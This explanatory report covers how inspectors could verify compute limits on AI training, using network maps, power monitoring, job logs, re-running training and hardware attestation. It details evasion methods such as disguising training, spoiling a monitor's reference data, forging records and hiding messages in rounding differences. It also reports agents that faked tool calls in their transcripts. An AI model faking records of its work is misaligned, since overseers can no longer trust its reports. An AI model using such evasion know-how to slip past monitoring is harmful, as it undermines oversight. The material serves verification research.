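Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights, mostly on groups of 128 H100s, with one copy of the model in each group. For each batch of data, a group had to send out a gradient for every weight and receive the averages back. At two bytes per gradient, that is about 810 gigabytes in each direction. A batch took 6.2 seconds, so each group needed about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

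The same 128 chips need very little outside bandwidth to answer questions, because only text goes in and out. Scher and Thiergart estimate 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.

Developers can narrow that gap by having groups train separately for many steps before they compare results, and by compressing what the groups send. Scher and Thiergart think each change could cut the traffic about 100-fold, which would bring it down to 13 megabytes per second, still about 150 times what inference needs. The figure is rough, as they say, because the evidence for training separately comes mainly from models with about a billion weights or fewer, and the evidence for compression comes from fine-tuning.

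### What inspectors can learn from the network

The cables show which chips could work together. Inspectors would follow the fibers from one rack to a first layer of switches, then to the layers above, and note which other racks connect to the same switches. Each fiber has an optical transceiver at both ends, a small plug that converts electrical signals to light. Its label usually gives its speed, commonly 400 or 800 gigabits per second. Inspectors could add up the speeds at each layer to find the largest group of chips that could train a single model together.

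*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that a developer could report only part of a run unless overseers know how the cluster was configured and which devices it included. A map of the network would let inspectors ask why a declared run used 4,000 chips when the same switches connect 20,000.

Inspectors would have to trace every cable, because a few fibers can join two halls. If each hall first averages its own gradients, only one combined set has to cross in each direction. For a model like Llama 3.1, that takes about one terabit per second each way, or three 400-gigabit links. A site could therefore spread one training run across two halls that may look like separate clusters, with 10,000 fast links inside each hall and only three between them.

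The same arithmetic applies to lines that leave the site. About a terabit per second would be enough to split a Llama-sized run between two data centers by the ordinary method. With the savings that Scher and Thiergart assume, each group of 128 chips would need only about 100 megabits per second, which many homes have. Low outside capacity is therefore good evidence against an ordinary multi-site run, but weak evidence against one designed for slow links.

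Like the chip count, the map gives an upper limit. Switch software can divide one physical network into several, and an operator could undo the division after the inspectors left. An operator could also unplug cables before the inspection, so empty ports, unused transceivers and unconnected fibers would be worth asking about.

Most switches also count the data passing through each port, and these counts could show the current pattern of traffic. A training run would tend to produce large, regular bursts across many racks at once, while traffic from customers' requests would be less regular. But the operator controls the switches and could alter the counts. Recording the traffic itself would give better evidence, though inspectors would normally have to install the equipment beforehand.

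A host that wanted to clear itself of suspicion could offer to restrict the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connection between each group of 128 chips and the outside to one megabit per second, which is enough for text but would slow even an efficient distributed training run about 100-fold. Inspectors could check the restriction by looking at the equipment, without reading any code. Loading Llama 3.1 through such a link would take about 75 days, so the host would need to open the links from time to time. For a visit of a few days, though, the host might load its models first and then unplug the cables between groups.

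### Why the layout does not settle the use

Fast links are also useful for inference. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of the model needs at least 11 chips, which exchange data for every token they produce. A rack of 72 tightly linked accelerators is therefore as suitable for serving a large model as for training one.

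A network that joins thousands of chips is stronger evidence of training, because copies of a model don't need to exchange gradients to answer questions. But a company that trains in some months and serves customers in others has good reason to build every hall for training, the more demanding job. Inspectors who found such a network would learn that the operator could carry out a large training run, but not whether one was under way.

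Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. About four fifths of the chips in Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam were running inference, so an inspector who examined one chip at random would probably have seen only inference. Scher and Thiergart warn that weight updates could become a small share of the total computation if developers use most of it to generate training data.

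The inference chips could even be in another building, since they mainly have to send back text. But they need fresh copies of the weights as training proceeds, and those transfers may be the best clue. A model that serves customers can keep the same weights for weeks. If a group of chips received several hundred gigabytes every few minutes, inspectors could reasonably ask whether the model's weights were being updated.

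### How the current differs

Idle chips are easy to identify by their power draw. AMD's MI300X draws about 170 watts when nearly idle, according to *Minos* (2026), against a rated limit of 750 watts. Training and inference are harder to tell apart by the amount of power alone. In the same measurements, the chip repeatedly exceeded its rated limit while running only inference on a small Llama model.

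The timing is more informative. Training and inference both run data forward through the model, but only training computes gradients and updates the weights. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that the update makes training stand out most, because the chip spends the update waiting for memory and its power draw briefly drops.

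In a large training run, the chips go through each step together. They draw about 30% less power while exchanging gradients than while computing, so the load of a whole hall can rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Inference servers constantly add and remove customers' requests, which usually prevents a steady rhythm.

Total energy use can't replace this detail. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that an operator could match the expected use of an A100 while hiding extra computation equal to at least 41% of its declared capacity.

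NVIDIA's chips already report their power, temperature, memory use and similar figures, so inspectors with a login could collect these readings from a whole site without installing anything. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected them once a second for 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and five seconds of data worked nearly as well as thirty. Accuracy fell to 43% on the hardest disguised jobs. A bigger problem for an inspection is that the readings come through the operator's software, which could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume that some future hardware protection prevents this.

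An external sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They used five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The most successful disguise mixed inference with a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small number of added weights. Software trained on the other three disguises detected this one 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after they added a rule to detect the drop in power during the weight update.

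### A monitor that knows only the permitted work

Both methods learn from examples of training, so they may miss a disguise that nobody has thought of. Scher and Thiergart suggested recording the permitted work instead and investigating anything that looks different. Kimpson (2026) tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200, again with an external coil. All the AI work used the same model design, with 168 million weights. The permitted work was idling and the two stages of inference: reading a prompt, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, and generating the answer, which depends more on memory. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of this work and used separate recordings to set an alarm threshold. The software then scored each five-second window by how much it differed from the permitted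 work.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both on the chip at once. Kimpson also ran the monitor continuously over a day of recordings, which included 188 complete episodes of training hidden in periods of inference. The episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes, and the monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

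The monitor raised one alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated answers for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no alarms while the chip was generating answers, but that period was too short to rule out a true rate of about six alarms an hour.

The monitor's weak point was its reference, the set of recordings it used as examples of permitted work. Some faults in the reference would have been obvious to anyone using the monitor. When Kimpson left out all recordings of idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time.

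Other faults gave no visible sign. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training (18 windows) to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the threshold, the monitor missed every window of the hardest disguised run but raised no extra alarms on permitted work. Training in the recordings used to fit the model had a similar effect. When it made up 7% of those recordings, the monitor missed all of an ordinary fine-tuning run.

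A verifier can look for silent faults by running known training and checking that the monitor reacts. This test exposed one faulty monitor, which flagged only 0.17% of the known training. It didn't expose the monitor whose threshold recordings included 90 seconds of training, because that monitor still caught more than 99% of undisguised training. Kimpson concludes that the test job has to resemble the disguised work inspectors are worried about.

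An alarm also doesn't establish that anyone was training. Programs unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time because the operator had not declared them. The monitor flagged a run that went through every step of training and then discarded the updates. Inspectors would have to treat an alarm as a reason to look at the code.

Kimpson tested one chip, one small model and disguises that nobody had tuned against the monitor. The tests left out the disguise that gave Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble. The detection rates also count only windows that contain a complete training step. Llama 3.1's steps took 6.2 seconds, so a five-second window could never contain one. Larger models would probably need longer windows, and nobody has shown how well those work.

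### From one chip to a large site

#### Who supplies the reference

For a visit of a few days, the reference is probably the hardest part to get right. It has to come from the operator's own machines, where the operator controls the software, and 90 seconds of training could spoil it. Inspectors would need to choose the machines, watch the recording and read the code while it ran. Even then, they might not be sure it was the right code. A host that allowed this would already have given inspectors a more direct way to find out what those machines do.

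An inspection may also be too short to record a reliable reference. In a small check, Kimpson made references from a few minutes of inference on a single day, and comparing against them wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Recording over several days would help, but it could use up most of an 84-hour inspection. The reference must also include every kind of permitted work, which might be manageable at a site that serves three models, but hardly at a cloud data center with hundreds of customers.

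Inspectors could bring software trained on data from their own chips, but it may not work well on the chips they inspect. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's software from their published data and tested them on the new recordings, which also came from an H200. The version trained without disguised examples missed the hardest hidden run completely, while the version trained with them caught that run but labeled all of the permitted prompt-reading as training, and inspectors couldn't have known in advance which mistake to expect.

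#### How many sensors

Baker and colleagues think that a small margin of error may require one sensor for every chip. At a site with 100,000 chips, no team could fit them all in a few days. Fitting even one can be difficult, because measuring a single chip precisely may require altering the server to put a device between the chip and its power supply. Kimpson's chip, by contrast, was on a separate card with its own power cable.

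Inspectors could instead clamp sensors onto the cables of a random sample of racks. As with opening racks, a sample of 30 would probably include at least one rack used by a run that occupied a tenth of the site. But each sensor would pick up the combined current of 72 accelerators and everything else in the rack. Kimpson didn't test a coil that measured several chips at once, so the 99.9% figure may not apply.

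#### How false alarms multiply

An error rate that is tolerable for one chip produces many alarms at a large site. One alarm every 8.8 hours per chip would mean about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. This estimate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm on a mostly idle chip, but the true rate would have to be thousands of times lower for inspectors to investigate every alarm.

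Inspectors would do better to look at how many chips the software flags at once. Rahman and Tajdari's software correctly flagged 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If those rates held at a site with 100,000 chips, the software would flag about 98,900 chips if all of them were training and about 3,060 if none were.

| Chips in an undisguised run | Chips flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,060 |
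| 1,000 | 4,020 |
| 10,000 | 12,600 |
| 50,000 | 51,000 |

A run on 10,000 chips would be easy to detect. A run on 1,000 chips could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month, but it would raise the share of chips flagged by less than one percentage point, so inspectors would need to know the site's normal false-alarm rate very precisely. Marking the flagged chips on the network map would help, because chips in one run should share fast links, while false alarms might be scattered. But false alarms could also cluster if a harmless program ran on a thousand chips and the software mistakenly flagged it on all of them.

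#### One meter for the whole site

Inspectors could look for a training run with a single fast power meter, without measuring machines separately. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that looks for the rhythm of a large run in a whole site's power use. The software follows the rhythm as it speeds up or slows down, with a technique developed for sonar and later applied to the search for gravitational waves. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Billing meters usually record only one figure every several minutes, so old bills can't show the rhythm, but inspectors could clamp a suitable meter onto the main cables when they arrived.

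In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without a large run. Of the eight disguises tested on the training schedule, only extreme variation in the amount of work between updates hid a large share of the five-minute periods. The strongest version hid up to 73% of them. With more data, the software still detected 44% of those runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, while keeping false alarms to about one site in a thousand. In a small experiment, this disguise increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93%.

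These results suit a short visit better than anything measured on single chips, but they come from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center and invented their own model of what inference looks like. They searched for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. Llama 3.1's 6.2-second batches correspond to about 0.16 cycles per second, below that range, so the software might have missed one of the best-documented large runs unless it detected some faster rhythm within each batch. The researchers say a verifier could extend the search to slower rhythms by analyzing longer stretches of data.

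In most of the simulations, the suspected run used 90% of the site's computing power. The software also detected runs that used only 20%, but a run on 10,000 H100-equivalents at a site the size of Colossus 2 would use less than 1%. Inspectors could improve their chances of detecting such a small run by metering each hall separately.

Batteries between the meter and the chips could flatten the rhythm, so inspectors would need to put the meter between the batteries and the chips. The batteries wouldn't be suspicious in themselves, because grid operators want data centers to smooth their loads. Some permitted work also produces a rhythm, such as running a large set of test questions through a model in batches. And if the site is allowed to do small training runs, a rhythm doesn't show a violation until inspectors know how many chips share it and for how long.

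The operator loses time or computation for as long as any of these disguises lasts, whereas stopping the run loses only the days of the visit. On the site with 100,000 H100s, an 84-hour stop would lose about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4% of what the site could do in 90 days. If the operator has paused the run before the inspectors switch on their sensors, the readings will be correct but won't show what the chips were doing the day before.

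## Job logs, checkpoints and other records of past work

Inspectors need records to learn what the chips were doing before the visit. A large training run leaves many, because developers have to restart it after failures, compare it with earlier runs and pay for the machines.

### What each record shows

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Job log | Which machines each job used, and when | Operator |
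| Chip telemetry | How hard each chip was working | Operator |
| Network counters | How much data passed through each port | Operator |
| Storage use | Sudden growth when the software saves checkpoints | Operator |
| Repair records | Which machines failed, and when | Operator and hardware supplier |
| Checkpoints | The model's size and how far its training had gone | Customer |
| Experiment tracker | A run's settings, and its error as training went on | Customer |
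| Code repository | How developers set up a run, and who changed the code | Customer |
| Staff messages | What a run was for, and who knew about it | Customer |
| Cloud bills | How many machine-hours a customer bought | Customer and cloud provider |
| Electricity bills | How much energy the site used | Operator and utility |

Here, "customer" means whoever uses the chips. Where one company owns the machines and trains its own models, the operator is also the customer, and only suppliers and the utility hold independent records. When the customer rents the chips, the two companies hold different records. At Abilene, Oracle would have the machine records and OpenAI the checkpoints, so a false account would probably need help from both. A government could order every company in its own country to support a false account, but would have more trouble getting a foreign supplier's repair files changed.

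Inspectors would probably start with the job log. It records each job's chip-hours, which roughly indicate the job's size. The log is a less reliable guide to what the job was, because whoever submits a job chooses its name.

A checkpoint reveals much more about the work. The file's size roughly indicates how many weights the model has, and training software usually saves a count of the steps completed. Suppose inspectors find a checkpoint of a model with 200 billion weights, saved after 100,000 steps on batches of 10 million tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, the run had used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the MIRI draft's limit.

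Weights found at the data center could have come from another site or from a published model. A full checkpoint often also contains running averages of past gradients. Developers seldom release these averages, so finding them is better evidence of a run in progress, though the run could still have started elsewhere.

### Checking one record against another

Suppose the operator of the site with 100,000 H100s gives inspectors a job log for the past 30 days. The log lists every chip as busy for the first 10 days, then 65,000 as busy and 35,000 as idle for the other 20. The total is 55.2 million chip-hours of work and 16.8 million idle. If a busy chip draws 1 kW, including its share of the server, and an idle one draws 0.3 kW, the servers should have used about 60 GWh. But the electricity bill implies they used 72 GWh, after inspectors subtract the energy used by cooling and network equipment.

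The extra 12 GWh matches what the 35,000 chips would have added if they had been working. At 40% utilization, they could have completed a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The operator might reply that the busy chips used more power than the inspectors assumed, but those chips would have had to average 1.2 kW each. Latif and colleagues measured at most about 1.05 kW per chip when they trained models on an H100 server.

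Repair records could show where the extra work took place. Reflection's software recovered 103 times while pre-training Beam, or about once every 31,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 16.8 million chip-hours of training would involve about 540 recoveries. If machines in the supposedly idle halls recorded hundreds of errors and restarts, they were probably not idle. The supplier's list of replaced chips would help less, because at the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, the hidden work would account for only about nine of the roughly 38 chips the whole site would replace in a month.

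Checkpoint dates could then connect the activity to training. A large run saves files of up to several terabytes at fairly regular intervals, so the site's storage might fill in steps during those 20 days. Someone with the right access can change a file's date, but they would also have to alter the backups, the history of free disk space and the network counters to match. If all these records pointed to the same halls and 20 days, they would be much stronger evidence than the electricity bill alone.

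An inspector relying on the bill could still miss a smaller violation, since a 5% error in the 72 GWh would be enough to hide a run of 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

A more careful violator would list the 35,000 chips as answering customers' questions, and the energy would then match. Inspectors could check whether the customers existed. That many chips would exchange about 40 terabytes with users in 20 days, at the rate of text traffic that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates for a model like Llama 3.1. Customers should also have paid for the service. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether an organization's cash flows add up and whether its claimed work makes sense for it. They would be suspicious of an AI company that said it had spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. These checks work less well when a company says it was testing its own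 models, since that work has no outside customers and may send little data out of the building.

### Missing records and false ones

One person with the right password can delete a job log, and the operator can blame a failed disk or a routine cleanup. The inspectors then can't clear the site, but they may not be able to show a violation either. To be cleared, an operator hiding a training run needs a false history that fits the electricity bills, repairs, storage, customers' accounts and what the staff remember. It also has to fit evidence the operator may not know about, such as an informant's report. Inspectors can decide which records to compare after the operator has handed them all over.

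An agreement could discourage operators from deleting records by treating deletion as a violation. Shavit compares a refusal to cooperate to one in a financial audit, where refusing is itself a sign of guilt. For this to be fair, the agreement would have to specify which records operators must keep and for how long, since a company might otherwise delete records only to save disk space.

AI tools make it easier to fabricate records of past work. A model can write months of plausible messages and code changes and keep the details consistent across thousands of files. This once would have taken a team of people, any of whom might have revealed the deception. Agents have also falsified records of their own work. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes an investigation of agent transcripts. The investigators estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately faked tool calls,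 in which the agent had run a different command from the one shown. The faking they found was small in scale and easy to spot, but they pointed out that fully successful tampering would leave no evidence in the transcript.

Convincing training statistics are also easy to forge. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, forged the statistics for part of a training run and tested whether three automated detectors could identify the forgery. The detectors scored a forged run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%.

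Inspectors can use AI as well, to read every message and compare every date. But if both sides have good tools, records that merely look right would lose much of their value. Inspectors would have to rely more on records the operator can't edit and on computations they can repeat themselves.

### Re-running parts of the training

Shavit proposed the best-known scheme for repeating a computation in 2023. It combines a small record on each chip with a much larger one that the developer keeps:

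1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. It then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and stores it where the operator can't rewrite it.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the run's settings, its data in order, and checkpoints from along the way.
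3. Inspectors choose chips at random, examine them for tampering and read the hashes. For each one, the developer must produce the matching weights and the transcript of the training that led to them.
4. Inspectors pick pairs of neighboring checkpoints from the transcript. They load the earlier one, repeat the training on the recorded data, and compare the result with the later one.

The random timing stops an operator from swapping in harmless weights just before each copy. In Shavit's example, a chip saves a copy every ten days on average. A chip that trained for 30 days would have a 95% chance of holding at least one hash from the run, but after three days the chance would be only 26%. Inspectors looking for a short run would need more frequent copies or a larger sample of chips.

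Most of this has to be in place before the run starts. The chips need firmware that saves the hashes and that the operator can't replace, and inspectors need a list of who owns which chips. Developers have to keep transcripts of small runs as well as large ones, because a piece of the weights doesn't show how big the run was. Inspectors also need a cluster that both sides trust, where they can repeat the training. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

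Inspectors who arrive without any of this could still repeat parts of the declared training if the operator has kept the code, data and checkpoints. They could establish that the declared work was real, but without the hashes they couldn't tie it to particular chips.

#### Why the results differ slightly

Computers round off most of the numbers they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order. These small differences grow as training continues, so two repetitions of a long run diverge even if both are done honestly. Inspectors therefore repeat short segments and accept a result that is close enough to the original.

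*OVIG* (2026) proposes a way to check training from its gradients. Developers can force their chips to give identical results each time they repeat a computation, but *OVIG* notes that this can raise costs or change how the training runs. Its method instead measures how much the results of honest repetitions vary and uses that to set how large a difference to accept.

A loose tolerance makes it easier for a forged record to pass. Nguyen and colleagues measured the error as the distance between the repeated result and the recorded one, divided by how far the weights moved during the repeated segment. A perfect match scores 0, and the forged segments in their tests scored 1. A small tolerance was enough for two of their three types of model. For the third, an image classifier, results varied so much even without forgery that the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, and one partly forged segment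 passed with an error of 0.58.

#### What later research broke and repaired

Shavit's re-running step comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which addressed the different problem of proving who trained a model that someone else may have stolen. That method only has to make faking a record more expensive than honest training, because a thief would then gain nothing by faking one. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) uses the same standard and accepts that a forger with unlimited resources will always succeed. As Shavit points out, a government hiding a prohibited run might be willing to pay twice the cost of the run. Unlike a thief, it would also have the genuine record to work from.

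Even the original standard proved hard to meet. The first method checked only segments chosen by a rule of thumb, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed that records could pass despite containing steps that honest training could not produce.

Researchers have since proposed several fixes. Baker and colleagues describe tests by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud that require random starting weights and a random order of data, and verify that each checkpoint has memorized the data it saw most recently. These tests would make it much harder for a forger to design a sequence of data that leads to a chosen result. But reinforcement learning creates much of its data during the run, so nobody can set the order of that data in advance. The tests have also had only limited trials.

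In a scheme proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, the developer commits to its checkpoints during training by publishing a hash of them, and inspectors choose which segments to repeat only after that. If a share s of the run is false, inspectors who repeat k segments will miss it with a probability of at most (1 − s)^k, as with sampling racks. In tests that repeated ten segments, forged runs passed 31% to 47% of the time when a tenth of the run was false, 2% to 4% when three tenths were, and never when half was. The tests used tiny models, with at most about 500,000 weights, and none of the forgeries was designed to survive re-running.

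The same formula gives the inspectors' workload at a large site. Suppose the operator of the 100,000 H100s has to account for 90 days of chip time and has invented just enough permitted work to cover a prohibited run. The table shows how many randomly chosen segments inspectors would have to repeat for a 95% chance of including a false one. It assumes that each segment takes 1,000 chip-hours, about ten minutes of Beam's pre-training, and that the trusted cluster has 1,000 H100s.

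| Size of the hidden run | Share of chip time invented | Segments to repeat | Time on the trusted cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.3% | 930 | 39 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3% | 92 | 4 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32% | 8 | 8 hours |

Inspectors could therefore test for a very large hidden run during a visit, but testing for the smallest runs would take weeks. Before choosing which segments to check, they should have the operator hand over hashes of all its records, preferably in the first hour. An operator that hadn't prepared a false record would then have little time to compute one.

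#### Real work that took less time than claimed

An operator could also declare a genuine run and exaggerate how long it took. Baker and colleagues describe a safeguard in which inspectors assume that declared work ran efficiently and count only the chip-hours it would then have needed. This can make an honest developer look guilty. Beam's pre-training would have needed about 1 million chip-hours at 40% utilization, but Reflection's chips spent about 3.2 million on it. Inspectors would treat the other 2.2 million as unexplained, and at 40% utilization that would be enough for a second run twice the size of the first.

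Timing the repeated segments on the same type of chip would reduce this gap, because inspectors would measure how fast the code runs. They would still need the repair records to confirm the time lost to failures.

Repeating the work also makes power readings more useful, because an operation's energy use depends on the number format, the clock speed and the values being processed. In the worst case Kimpson and colleagues considered, power readings from an A100 couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster format. It fell to 5.9% when the inspectors could repeat the declared work under observed conditions and the operator accepted every other restriction in the analysis. If 5.9% also applied to 100,000 H100s, an operator could still hide up to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days.

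### Asking people and reading code

A large training run is hard to hide from the people who work on it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice something, such as data center staff. But a secret project would involve as few people as possible, and the number it needs is falling as AI does more of the engineering.

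Interviews would work best with specific questions. In the example above, inspectors could ask technicians separately who was on call during the 20 days and which machines they repaired in the halls listed as idle. A group can rehearse a denial more easily than a consistent account of every night shift. Baker and colleagues also suggest showing employees the parts of the operator's declaration that they should know about. An engineer who doesn't know of any violation might still notice that a declared job didn't happen.

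Whistleblowers need a way to talk without their company finding out. An agreement could require companies to send many employees to regular meetings in a building that the inspectors control. If every meeting were the same length, the company couldn't tell who had reported something. Inspectors on a short visit could similarly interview everyone for the same length of time.

Money and protection could also encourage people to report violations. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. He adds that asylum for a whistleblower's family might help. Employees would need to believe such offers and know about them long before an inspection. A simpler measure is to have at least five employees from different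 divisions sign statements that no banned research is under way, but Scher expects this to fail against a highly competent violator.

Inspectors could leave much of the code review to AI. Scher describes systems that would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations. As with a program that screens the job log, outsiders have to be sure the review covers everything it should. Scher adds that the AI has to be competent, hard to trick and not working against the inspection. Inspectors would also need to match each version of the code to an entry in the job log, because a repository contains many programs that nobody ran at scale.

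Choussat and Khoja have this kind of material in mind when they argue that AI companies already log enough for outside auditors. Companies have also shown they can give outsiders access to sensitive systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. But existing monitoring has gaps even where nobody is hiding a run. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the METR researcher placed inside Anthropic found cloud jobs that the company's monitoring didn't cover.

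A more basic objection is that the company under suspicion controls the logs, including what the system records, who can edit the entries and how long they are kept. Giving inspectors a read-only login doesn't stop the company from changing the records. Scher therefore rates records supplied on request as weaker evidence than auditors who work at the company full time. Copies that an outside party had stored all along, or entries that the hardware had signed, would be harder to dispute. Without them, inspectors should compare the log's total chip-hours with the electricity bill before they examine individual jobs, because even a careful reading of the log won't reveal a job that is missing from it.

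## Attested workloads and monitoring installed in advance

Inspectors could rely more on a job log if the hardware had signed each entry with a key that the operator couldn't access. Recent AI chips can already sign statements about themselves. Equipment outside the chips could also keep a record, but someone would have to install it before the suspicion arose.

### How a chip attests to its software

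On an NVIDIA H100, attestation works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate that ties the matching public key to that chip.
2. When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of its firmware. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
3. An inspector sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip puts the number and its measurements into a report and signs the report with the secret key.
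4. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the values that the manufacturer publishes for each approved version.

The random number stops an operator from presenting an old report as a new one. If anyone has changed the firmware, its hash will differ from the published value.

The H100's report covers its identity, firmware and security settings, but not the AI program it is running. Inspectors need a second report, from the server's main processor, to identify that program. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can load software into a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a measurement of that software. Together, the two reports can show that a server with a genuine H100 started a particular piece of software. The operator has to set this up before the work begins, so inspectors can't use it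 to find out what an unprepared site was doing last week.

The chips' own reports would still help with the count, because inspectors could query thousands of chips over the network in a few hours.

### What a valid report leaves open

An approved training program can fine-tune a small model or pre-train a banned one, depending on its settings and data, and its measurement may be identical in both cases. An agreement could avoid this by approving only software that can't train at all, such as an inference program locked to one set of weights. A valid attestation report would then be much stronger evidence of compliance, though the chips could still generate training data for a model in another building.

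Attestation also can't reveal a chip that nobody queried. If inspectors collect 90,000 valid reports at a site with 100,000 chips, the operator could be training on the other 10,000. Inspectors would have to match the reports to the hardware in the racks, because a signature doesn't show where a chip is. Each report describes only one moment, so to cover a month, the chips would have to keep producing reports and someone other than the operator would have to store them.

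Inspectors can trust a chip's signed report only as much as they trust the company that issued the signing key. American inspectors might accept NVIDIA's certificates at a foreign site that uses its chips. Chinese inspectors at an American site would have less reason to accept them, because the US government could order NVIDIA to certify false reports. American inspectors would have the same worry about Huawei chips in China. Attestation is least convincing when the host and the manufacturer answer to the same government, as they do at many of the largest sites in both countries.

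Having both sides examine the chips probably wouldn't solve this. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. The change was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, but according to Cankaya, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. People with physical access to a machine have also repeatedly broken the protections around attestation keys, and the operator of a suspected site has unrestricted physical access.

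Attestation belongs to one of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe. Using several layers helps because a violator has to get past all of them. If three layers each missed 30% of violations, and their failures were independent, 2.7% of violations would get past all three. The real figure would probably be higher, because an operator that controls the building may find one trick that defeats several layers.

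### Fingerprinting the traffic

Inspectors wouldn't have to trust the chips if they had a reliable record of everything that entered and left the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a gateway that would create this record. It would sit on every line between the cluster and the outside world, compute a hash of each group of data packets, and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the host kept the data. Inspectors could later choose any hash and demand the data behind it. The host couldn't substitute something harmless, because the hash wouldn't match. A secure facility would then repeat the declared computation and check that the result matches the data.

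Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A splitter made of fused glass fibers sends the host a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, so the host can recompute each hash and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Both sides can examine the splitter, which contains no electronics.

The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in features of the traffic such as the timing of packets or the spare fields in their headers. It would release packets on a fixed schedule and overwrite the spare fields with random values. To generate the random values, each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two, so neither side could choose the result.

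Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 100,000 accelerators, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out about 40 gigabytes of data every second. Storing a year of that data would take about 1,260 petabytes, or roughly €22.5 million in hard drives, which they estimate is less than 1% of the cost of such a site. These figures assume that the site wraps every token in its own 200-byte message, so a real system could need far less storage.

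Inspectors could work out the contents of very short messages from their hashes by hashing every likely phrase and looking for matches. The researchers calculate that a specialized chip could guess a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing many packets together.

#### What could still get out

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Because of rounding differences, a check that repeats the computation must accept slightly different answers, and an operator could use those differences to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues put the capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. On 200,000 accelerators at full speed, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures could carry only about a kilobit a day.

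Exact repetition would close the larger leak. Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible if the operator records the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips handled at once. But his demonstration used a model with only 4 billion weights.

The design rests mainly on calculations. The researchers ran a small software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. The 100,000-accelerator site would need about 8,000 times that rate. They had not built the hardware, although commercial devices already do parts of the job at 100 gigabits per second or more. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, has used dozens of similar taps to record trading traffic.

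The gateway would make it hard to get the results of a prohibited run out of the building, but it wouldn't prevent the run. An operator could finish training, leave the weights in storage and wait for the monitoring to end. The design also fails if data can leave by any other route, so inspectors would still have to guard the building.

### Random checks on committed records

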